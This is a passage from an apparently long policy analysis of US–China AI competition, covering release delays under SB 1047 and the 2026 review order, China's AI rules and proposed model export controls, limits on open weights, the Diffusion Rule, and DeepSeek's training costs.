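A one-month delay therefore shortens a four-month lead by at most a quarter, and an eight-month lead by at most an eighth. The leader would lose its whole lead only if the delay were longer than the lead and the follower didn't depend on the leader. The 90-day draft would have come fairly close to erasing a four-month lead if Chinese developers were fully independent. They probably rely on American models to some extent, so the loss would be smaller. Chinese developers may also face delays under China's own rules.

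The 30-day window may not delay a release by a full month either. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that 30 days is a maximum and can overlap with testing the developer would do anyway. The order also gives the government no power to block a release. Still, Conner (2026) describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't easily check how long it delays models.

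The calculation also concerns release dates, which matter most for winning customers. A developer can keep using an unreleased model for its own research while the government examines it, so the country's lead in what its laboratories can do may stay the same even as the gap between public releases narrows.

### When delays compound

A critic can answer that small delays add up. They do if a rule interrupts development, but not if it only postpones releases. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every four months, and each release waits a month while work on the next model continues. Models due in January, May and September then come out in February, June and October. They are still four months apart, so an independent follower gains one month in total.

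If the developer has to stop all work for a month after each model, it finishes one every five months, or four models in twenty months instead of five. An independent follower that started one model behind would catch up in that time. One that started two models, or eight months, behind would need forty months. The United States could therefore lose its lead under a rule that repeatedly interrupts development, even if each interruption was short.

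SB 1047 was mostly of the milder kind. It set no waiting period, though a developer had to write its safety protocol before it began training. That might have delayed the first covered model, but the developer could have reused much of the protocol for the next. If tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the model's release could have been delayed indefinitely. A critic who objects to that delay on competitive grounds has to argue that falling behind is worse than releasing the model.

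Senator Wiener argued in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that the large developers had already promised to do the testing, so the bill only held them to that promise. Zvi took a similar view in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, where he summarized most of the safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Wiener did not estimate how long compliance would take. Lofgren and a16z reasonably objected that standard tests for these dangers did not yet exist. A developer that doesn't know which tests will satisfy an auditor or a court may spend more time on legal caution than on testing.

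Experience since then gives little support to the fear that regulation would let Chinese developers take the lead. Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and by October no Chinese model had led Epoch AI's capability index. This is weak evidence, because the law's requirements are light and many other things affected the race.

### Small developers

Reason argues that state AI laws favor large companies, which have the legal departments to cope with them, over start-ups short of money. On this view, regulation gives large companies a moat they would otherwise lack. The frontier laws try to avoid this with high thresholds. In its letter, a16z replied that start-ups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many had raised that much from investors, whereas SB 1047 counted only the cost of computing for a single model.

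The bill applied only to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so cheaper computing would have taken some models out of its scope. If the price of computing halved, a $150 million training run would cost $75 million and no longer be covered. Better algorithms would also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Midha correctly expected both trends but thought they would soon make the bill apply to small developers. They suggest instead that the bill would have covered too few models, as Newsom complained.

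Small companies could still have suffered indirectly. Many of them build on open models that larger companies publish, and Lofgren feared that publication would stop. Wiener partly addressed this concern by limiting key requirements to models "controlled by the developer" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), so Meta would not have needed the ability to shut down copies on other people's computers. Before publishing a model, Meta would still have had to judge whether it posed an unreasonable risk. A cautious company might have kept its weights private, and start-ups would then have had to pay for access or build on Chinese models.

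### Does the danger arrive anyway?

The futility objection is stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will provide them, so making an American model refuse does little good if an equally capable Chinese one will answer. But if an American company's model damages a power grid while acting on its own, an equally unsafe Chinese model does not reduce the damage, and two unsafe models will probably cause more accidents than one. SB 1047 covered both kinds of harm, so the objection applied to only part of it.

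Rules can also bind foreign developers. Wiener said that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, as the state's privacy law does. But a16z argued that the bill had no stated connection to California and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. The final text did define a developer without reference to location. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide the question.

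Lofgren and a16z warned that companies might avoid California, noting that Meta had withheld AI products from Europe because of European rules. Europeans went without those products, but the example also shows that a large market can influence a foreign company. A Chinese company that wanted to sell in such a market would have to meet the same requirements as its American competitors, though its work at home and its sales elsewhere could continue as before.

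Downloadable models are harder to control. A Chinese developer can post weights online without an office, customers or assets in California. SB 1047 would have put duties on those who trained models and those who rented out the computing to do so, but it would have done little to restrict someone who only downloaded one. Howard adds that users can change a model after its release with little extra training. The makers of Dolphin, a modified version of Qwen 2, used about 0.03% of the original training time. Dolphin's output described Taiwan as a sovereign state, whereas Qwen 2's had described it as "an inseparable part of China". Users can remove safety training in much the same way, even if the original developer complied with every rule.

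Howard proposes regulating deployed systems, meaning the services people build with models, instead of the release of weights. The government could then hold an American company responsible for a service that runs on Chinese weights. This approach would do less about a criminal running the same weights on a private computer.

A rule that can't stop a danger from spreading may still delay its spread. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026 and expanded this to about 200 in June. If an open-weight model matches Mythos after seven months, those organisations will have had up to seven months to find and fix flaws before everyone has an equally capable tool. They would have had no head start if Anthropic had published the weights at once. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, but the June order encourages something similar by letting developers and the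 government choose trusted partners for early access.

A short lag is also a reason to pass laws early. SB 1047 took about seven months to get from introduction to veto, which is about how long open models now take to match the leading ones in many tests. If legislators wait until a leading model shows a dangerous ability, open models may have it before a law can take effect. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes a warning that rules based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting for better evidence could "leave society unprepared".

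A few months' delay helps some defenders far more than others. A software company that can fix a flaw and update its customers within weeks gains a lot from a four-month delay. A hospital whose old equipment can't be updated gains almost nothing, because it will be just as exposed when the open model arrives.

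## Does China regulate AI less strictly than the United States?

No. China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, and the main ones apply before the public can use a product. But most of them concern a model's output and how a service treats its users, and they do little about the catastrophic risks that American frontier laws address. In October 2026 Beijing also proposed export licences for its most advanced models, which casts doubt on the common assumption that Chinese weights will always be available.

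### The assumption and its critics

The competitive-loss objection assumes that Chinese developers are less strictly regulated than American ones. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, claimed in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". At the May 2023 hearing where he proposed licences, Altman warned that regulation might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Three years later, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of his June 2026 order hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

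Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, quoted Schmidt and Altman and called such fears overblown. Their two main reasons were that Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind and relied heavily on American research, and that Chinese developers already worked under tighter rules than American ones. The gap has since shrunk to months, so the first reason is now much weaker.

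Sheehan (2026) studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, he writes that China has had the world's "most extensive and burdensome" AI regulations for four years, and that it largely caught up with the United States in that time. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it a "fallacy" that America can't risk regulating AI because China won't. They acknowledge that heavy-handed rules can entrench established companies, and cite Europe as a warning.

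The argument for American regulation changed between 2023 and 2026. Toner and her co-authors thought China's rules might prove "a real impediment" to Chinese companies, which would give the United States room to regulate. Sheehan argues that the rules did not prevent China from catching up, so the United States could adopt milder rules without losing its lead. A supporter of regulation can't fully rely on both claims, because if regulation barely slows anyone, it matters little which country has more of it.

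### What Chinese developers must do

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. Its first AI rules date from 2021 and cover recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what appears in a feed. Companies file their algorithms in a public registry and must offer a "minor mode" with safeguards against addiction.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other generated media, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products. Toner, Xiao and Ding took this to mean that a company is responsible if its tool contradicts the Communist Party line.

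The 2023 measures on generative AI have had the most effect. Before offering a model to the public, a developer must pass a security assessment and file the model with the CAC. According to Sheehan, the tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. The model has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly", and the developer must screen its training data in a similar way. The CAC can fine a provider that breaks the rules, suspend its service or blacklist it.

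At first, some companies waited several months for approval. Others saw the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications. Sheehan says enforcement has since become more streamlined because officials have learned about the technology through years of meetings with companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. That is over twenty a month, so approval can't be reserved for a favoured few, though the count omits developers who failed or never applied.

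Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, and they display a model's filing number on the product. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. These rules fit a shift Sheehan describes, from guarding the censorship system towards protecting users from psychological harm and workers from losing their jobs to AI.

### Stricter about what?

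The table compares the two countries by type of obligation. It draws on Graylin and Rosenwasser's survey of the rules, with the export row updated to November 2026.

| Type of duty | China | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Test before public release, 90% pass mark | None for public release | None for public release |
| Transparency | Public registry; labels on AI-generated content | None in force | California: disclosure of training data; marking of AI content from August 2026 |
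| Companion chatbots and minors | Minor mode; rules on human-like services | A bill | California and New York: disclosure that the user is talking to AI; suicide and self-harm protocols |
| Catastrophic risk | Mostly outside the content tests | Voluntary 30-day cyber review | California: safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Export of weights | Registration; licences proposed | General licence rule rescinded in May 2025 | None |

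China is far stricter than the United States about political content. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's models are not even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Developers have only crude ways to control what a model will say, so a company that fears punishment blocks too much and makes its product less useful.

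China and the United States differ less in how strictly they protect AI consumers than one might expect from talk of an AI race. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, six months before China's rules on human-like AI services, and it lets users sue. A company that operates only in a state without such a law has far fewer duties, because Congress has passed no comparable law.

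Graylin and Rosenwasser put China's security assessment in the same row as the American cyber review and California's frontier law, under "frontier model pre-release review". They mark the Chinese rule as enforced and the American ones as still phasing in. The comparison is misleading, because a test of political answers is almost no help in judging whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A model could also give 300 wrong answers to 3,000 questions and still pass. A censor may be able to tolerate a 10% failure rate, but the same rate would be disastrous for a model asked how to make a nerve agent.

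The federal government once required basic safety reporting from AI companies, but Trump rescinded Biden's order imposing it when he returned to office (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Washington can still act abruptly, whereas Chinese developers at least know which tests they have to pass. In June 2026, the BIS told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, and the company withdrew them for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality.

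### How much do the rules slow China down?

China's progress under these rules is good evidence that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete. It is weaker evidence that regulation has no drawbacks, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without the rules. They were also following other companies, and a delay may hurt a company that can copy a leader's methods less than it would hurt the leader.

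The Chinese duties apply when a developer offers a service to the public, which also limits the burden. They can delay a release but don't interrupt research. The draft of April 2023 would have gone further, covering research practices and requiring developers to verify the truth of their training data. China's experience so far offers little guidance on an American law that stopped training runs, because that would be a different kind of burden.

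Strict Chinese rules make it less likely that China will race ahead unhindered, but they do not cancel out a new American delay. Evaluators measure the lag between actual releases, so an estimate of six months already includes any delay that Chinese regulation causes. If Chinese review holds a model back by two months and the United States then introduces a one-month wait, an independent follower would still gain a month, and the measured lag would fall from six months to five.

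State support may offset some of the burden. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft comparison of the two countries, describes China's central government as more active in coordinating companies. Beijing steers where data centres go, whereas New York's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on new ones in June 2026. Another article in Lawfare describes the little resistance AI appears to face in China as a competitive advantage.

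State direction also has drawbacks for developers. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, even though it outperformed the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider this the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to build human-level AI. It could equally mean that Beijing expects a long race and wants its own chip industry to be ready for it.

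Sheehan thinks policy matters far less than capital, researchers and computing power, and he credits American companies' recent gains to their advantage in capital and computing. If he is right, the rules in either country probably explain little of the gap, and opponents of the 30-day review were worrying about the wrong thing.

### China's draft export controls on models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. Beijing had already added some algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after Trump threatened to ban TikTok.

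The most important item concerns the "core technology" of large models, including weights, source code and architecture. As Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out, exporters would need a licence if a model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

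The computing threshold is the same as in California's Senate Bill 53, but no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters.

The two thresholds give such different results because Chinese developers favour "mixture of experts" designs, in which only a fraction of the model works on each token. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

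*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters active at once and *D* the number of training tokens. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active, going by its name. It would need some 175 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁶ operations, yet its total size already puts it over the other threshold.

The top-ten condition could apply much more widely. It counts rankings for overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the draft does not name a ranking body. A fairly weak model that is cheap and popular might therefore need a licence.

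The ministries also propose to ban exports of models that companies trained on China's "core data" and then offered as services. They would also ban exports of certain tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure. Exporters would need a licence for AI-assisted techniques for finding software flaws if the techniques met specified benchmarks.

How a model goes abroad matters as much as what it can do. The Commerce Ministry explained the main cases in answers to reporters, published by the news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

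| Route abroad for a model on the licensing list | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Use through an API (a programming interface), app or website | Not covered |
| Technology already in the public domain, including published weights | Not covered |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence |

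The ministry says automatic licensing would essentially let companies export as soon as they report, but Akin points out that it has not released all the details. The comment period ended on 15 November, and in early December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the list as a consultation draft.

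One part is already in force, and since 16 October companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign entity take control of it. Registration is not a licence, and the ministry says it wants the information partly to learn how much companies export. Within a week, an account run by China's state broadcaster claimed that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, as etnet reported in *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026).

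### Will Chinese weights remain available?

In the short run, the draft would change little for people who download Chinese models, because it does not restrict published weights. A company could find it easier to publish a large model than to install it privately for one foreign bank, because only publication would clearly qualify for an automatic licence. ChinaTalk adds that developers have a reason to release large models before the rules are final.

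The change could matter a lot in the longer term. DeepSeek, Z.ai and others have models near or above a trillion parameters, so their next models may well cross the size threshold. Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Most leading Chinese models would then need permission for export, and Beijing could stop their publication by ending automatic licensing.

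The proposed ban on attack tools might take effect sooner. Automatic licences would be available only for technologies on the licensing list, not for prohibited ones. If officials decided that a general-purpose model met the definition of a malicious-code generator, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights. It isn't clear that officials would read the definition so broadly, but advocates of containment in the United States worry most about the release of this kind of model.

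Beijing has reasons to let Chinese companies keep releasing their models' weights. Doing so has won them users and trust abroad, and national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen. But Beijing has tended to use its export-control catalogue to protect industries in which China leads. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the addition of battery technologies in July 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. If Chinese AI developers overtook American ones, Beijing would have more to lose by letting them release their weights.

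People who call American limits on open weights futile usually assume that a Chinese substitute will always be a few months away. Suppose the best open model is Chinese and six months behind, and Beijing then stops new releases. A year later, if no other country has filled the gap, the best open model will be 18 months behind. The limits would still be futile for anything the old models can do, such as finding simple software flaws, because their weights would stay online. But withholding American weights could limit access to abilities that appear after the cut-off.

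## Can the release or export of model weights be restricted when rivals publish theirs?

Yes, but restricting weights is most useful for abilities that no open model has yet, and it achieves little once someone else publishes a model that can do the same things. The one general US rule on exporting weights reflected this by exempting published models, and the government dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the government instead restricted who could use two closed models.

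### The case for limits

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made this case to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He said the growth of open models was heading down "a very dangerous path", because a model released without controls is "entirely out of your hands", according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, published by the senator's office.

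Amodei's main example in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) was biology. He said that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could help someone cause harm with biology, concentrating on steps that require knowledge missing from Google and textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. Anthropic had trained its own model to refuse such requests, but he warned that bad actors could repurpose a powerful open model. He listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way for a model to leave the country, and asked Congress to require new models to pass safety tests before release.

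Amodei described the biology findings only in outline, so the senators had to take them largely on trust from a company that sells closed models. He also gave figures that help the other side. He estimated that the efficiency of training algorithms doubles every year and that chip speed doubles every one to two years. At those rates, a capability that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 160 to 440 in three years. Keeping weights secret could delay the spread of a capability, but many more developers would soon be able to train it themselves.

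### The reply that limits only move users

The best-known reply came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in his July 2024 open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive. He said start-ups and universities would lose access, while the largest companies and America's adversaries would keep it. He also thought people should judge a model's harm against what anyone can quickly find with a search engine. Amodei had used much the same baseline a year earlier, so they differed mainly on how much models would add to what people could already find.

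Proponents of the no-moat argument add that equivalent models exist abroad, so an American restriction only moves users to foreign suppliers. The claim was true of mid-sized models in 2024, when two Chinese open models were stronger than Meta's Llama 3 70B. It was less true of Llama 3.1, which Meta released alongside the letter and described as the first open model at the frontier. If that description was right, users had no equivalent to move to. The developer of the strongest open model can argue only that a rival will soon match it.

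The point about theft also has limits. A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a published model is available to every criminal with enough computing power to run it. Developers can also make theft harder by improving security, but they can't recall weights they have published.

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that Meta would need to be selective about what it published because of the risks of "superintelligence" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

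### The first open model and the fifth

The US government's main study of the question, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), came out a week after Zuckerberg's letter. It comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of existing technologies, including closed models.

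Suppose amateurs carry out 20 attacks a year on hospital computers, using search engines, textbooks and closed models that usually refuse to help. Then a developer publishes the first open model that can guide an untrained person through such an attack, and the number rises to 100. The marginal risk of that release is 80 attacks a year. Three more developers publish similar models that are a little easier to use, and the number rises to 110. A fifth open model, which runs on a cheaper computer, raises it to 112. Its marginal risk is two attacks a year, although it is just as capable as the first.

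A ban on the fifth model would therefore prevent very little harm, and it would deprive the public of very little, since people with good uses for the model could use one of the other four. The ban would mainly hurt the developer, which would lose users to its rivals.

The first developer might answer that someone else would have published soon anyway. That reduces the marginal risk of its release but does not remove it. If the next open model would have arrived six months later, the first release causes 40 extra attacks in that time. A leading developer whose open rivals lag by four to eight months would cause between 27 and 53 extra attacks by publishing its weights.

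Real models are rarely equally strong. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than the open GLM-5.2. Publishing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would have added about 25 more.

Judging each release separately can miss the harm that releases cause together. If five developers publish equally capable models in the same week, and together these cause 80 attacks a year, each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model would have prevented almost none of them. The harm can also build up gradually. If a test allows each release to add up to ten attacks a year, ten releases that add eight each would all pass, and the total would again be 80. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before any open model had the relevant ability.

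The NTIA considered whether to restrict model weights, monitor them or simply promote openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict them for now. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA wanted officials to keep measuring how long open models take to match leading closed ones, and to consider limiting access if the evidence justified it.

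That advice was based partly on limited knowledge of how well different safeguards work. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter acknowledged this gap among experts and said that safeguards on closed models might turn out to give significant extra protection. If they do, closed models pose less risk than they appear to, so the first open model adds more risk.

### How the Diffusion Rule treated weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also created the first general US control on exporting model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The bureau would normally approve exports to 18 allies and partners, such as Britain and Japan,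 and refuse them elsewhere. But American and allied companies could store weights in most other countries without a licence if the facility met strict security standards.

The rule required no licence for published weights, whatever the model's size. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule did not inhibit publication "in any way". The bureau explained that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, believed the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. Restricting publication might also have failed in court. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that American courts have protected computer code as speech under the First Amendment.

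The threshold did move with the strongest open model. A note in the rule exempted any closed model that took fewer operations than one would need to train a model as capable as the best published one. A closed model that took *C* operations therefore needed a licence only if

*C* ≥ max(10²⁶, *M*),

where *M* is the number of operations needed to match the best published model. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The publisher could be anyone, so a Chinese company could have lifted the controls on an American one's exports by releasing a better model.

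The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule applied the no-moat premise only to models behind the frontier. The bureau expected foreign sources to keep supplying "increasingly powerful models", which would make controls on anything weaker than the frontier ineffective. But it reasoned that withholding the weights of frontier models would make a real difference, because adversaries could not train such models without thousands of advanced chips.

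The note worked poorly when an open model matched closed ones using less computation. Suppose an open model took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and was slightly better than a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶. According to the rule's introduction, closed models "less powerful" than the best open one would need no licence, so the closed model should have been exempt. But the note counted operations, and on a literal reading *M* was only 5 × 10²⁵, so the company would still have needed a licence to export the closed model, even though anyone could download a better one. Exporters could ask the bureau for a ruling, or rely on a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

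Like SB 1047's threshold, a fixed count of operations covers less over time. If Amodei was right that algorithms double in efficiency each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10²⁵ by November 2026, not far above what the largest released Chinese model had used. The rule's other exemption was generous by the same measure, since a company could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations of its own training to a published model and export the result freely without publishing it.

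*The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for controlling AI weights and then exempting most of them. The exemption did cover most models, but the criticism overstates the damage it did in January 2025, when no published model that the bureau knew of reached the threshold. The exemption would have become a serious gap if a developer had published a model at the frontier. It also gave foreign developers an odd incentive to publish their weights, because doing so would free their models from American control. Under the rule, the bureau claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, a reach that the law firm Gibson Dunn called "breathtaking" in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

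The security standards in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) addressed theft by requiring operators to limit how fast data could leave any system that gave access to controlled weights. If the weights could leak out within six months at the permitted speed, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would leak in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. Rules like these would not have stopped every spy, but they counter the claim that a company can do nothing to stop someone from taking its weights on a thumb drive.

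Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline that it would rescind it. The formal rescission came in November 2026.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Diffusion Rule had left foreigners free to use American models through apps and programming interfaces. The Commerce Department restricted this use on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter telling it to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company's two most capable models. Anthropic suspended both worldwide, because an internet address may show a customer's location but not their nationality. On 26 June the department granted a partial exemption, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

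American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain why a restriction might depend on a person's nationality. The Diffusion Rule had largely avoided this problem by exempting people who worked for American and allied companies from this part of its controls on model weights.

The government's reasons are harder to establish than those for the Diffusion Rule, which the bureau explained at length in the Federal Register. The letter's terms suggest that the government worried about what foreigners could do with the models' answers, since Anthropic had never offered them the weights. Foreigners might use the answers to plan cyberattacks or to train a rival model by distillation. CSIS's worry about leaks to a close competitor would justify excluding Chinese laboratories, but it does not explain why the order also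 covered a bank in London or a hospital in Tokyo.

Critics warned that the order would drive customers to other suppliers and damage trust in American ones. The first warning is more plausible for ordinary users than for dangerous ones. A company that wants help with routine programming can switch to GLM-5.2 or another open model and lose little. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network needs abilities that the open models of June 2026 mostly lacked. So the order could have driven away harmless customers while still denying attackers abilities they could not easily get elsewhere.

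The damage to trust depends on how close the substitutes are. A foreign firm might gain $1,000 a day from using Fable 5 and $900 a day from the best open model. Switching permanently would then cost it $36,500 a year. A 19-day suspension every year would cost $19,000 if the firm had no substitute ready, so it should stay with Fable 5. But if the open model were worth $950 a day, switching would cost only $18,250 a year, and the same yearly suspension would be just enough to make the firm leave. Customers therefore become less tolerant of interruptions as rival models catch up with the leader.

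Many firms would do better to keep both. If the firm in the first case had the open model ready as a backup, the suspension would cost it only $1,900, plus the cost of maintaining the backup. It would still appear in the sales figures as a loyal Anthropic customer, though it could now leave at short notice.

### Did users move to Chinese models?

The suspension provides little evidence either way. It covered only two models, so customers could turn to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic's own older models before considering a Chinese one. It also lasted only 19 days, and a large company may need longer than that to test and approve a new supplier.

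The timing also makes usage figures hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 came out four days after the letter, and Kimi K3 followed in July. Chinese models would probably have gained users that summer even if Fable 5 had never gone offline. A better test would compare Anthropic customers who lost access with similar OpenAI customers who did not. If the first group's use of Chinese models rose more, the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect. This comparison would still miss companies that downloaded open weights and ran them privately.

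Longer-term evidence shows that users adopt Chinese models, but it does not show that American restrictions are the reason. Alibaba's Qwen won users abroad while American companies were free to publish their own weights. Meta chose to become more cautious about publishing its weights, and Anthropic chose to keep its models closed. A legal limit on American weights might speed up the move to Chinese models, but removing the threat of a limit would not by itself reverse it.

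### Testing before publication

By July 2026, Kimi K3 had prompted calls in Washington for new restrictions, and Amodei was denying that he wanted a ban on open-weights models. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* quotes his denial and reports that he wanted compulsory safety tests for all models, open and closed. He still thought open weights were potentially riskier, wherever they came from, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. But in his statement, which Anthropic published, he wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. Limits on publication would not stop such a model. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter that month urging Washington not to curb open models.

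Amodei's position is consistent with his 2023 testimony, which also asked for tests before release. Whether such a test amounts to a ban depends on what a model has to do to pass. If it must keep refusing dangerous requests even after a determined user has retrained it, a highly capable open model would probably fail, and the test would work as a ban. If the tester checks only how the model behaves at release, a model could pass and be retrained to do dangerous things a week later. A test based on marginal risk would fall between these two. The tester would remove the safeguards, measure what the model can do, and compare the result with the best open model already available. The first open model with a dangerous ability might then fail, while later models with the same ability would pass.

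An American test could not stop a Chinese developer from posting weights online, so it would mainly affect American developers whose models were ahead of every open rival. The White House reportedly chose to leave open-weight models out of the voluntary review framework that it finalised in August 2026. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* took this as a possible sign that the administration wants American companies to release more open models. As reported, the framework covers closed models, which a developer can withdraw if reviewers miss something, but not open weights, which nobody can recall once they are published.

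## Did DeepSeek show that chip export controls fail?

DeepSeek did not show that chip export controls fail. It came within months of the leading American models, but it trained on Nvidia chips that the United States had let China buy until October 2023, so its success is weak evidence about the tighter controls that followed. Its later record suggests that a chip shortage does hold it back, although Chinese developers as a group had not clearly fallen further behind by the autumn of 2026.

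### The two models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and initially funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. The company released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model it made by giving V3 further trial-and-error training. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates V3 about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 about level with OpenAI's o1. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

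The NASDAQ fell more than 3% on 27 January, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Much of the alarm came from a report that V3 had cost only $5.6 million to train.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The figure is from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek multiplied the total hours its chips spent on the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip.

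| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, so the run would have kept them busy for about 57 days.

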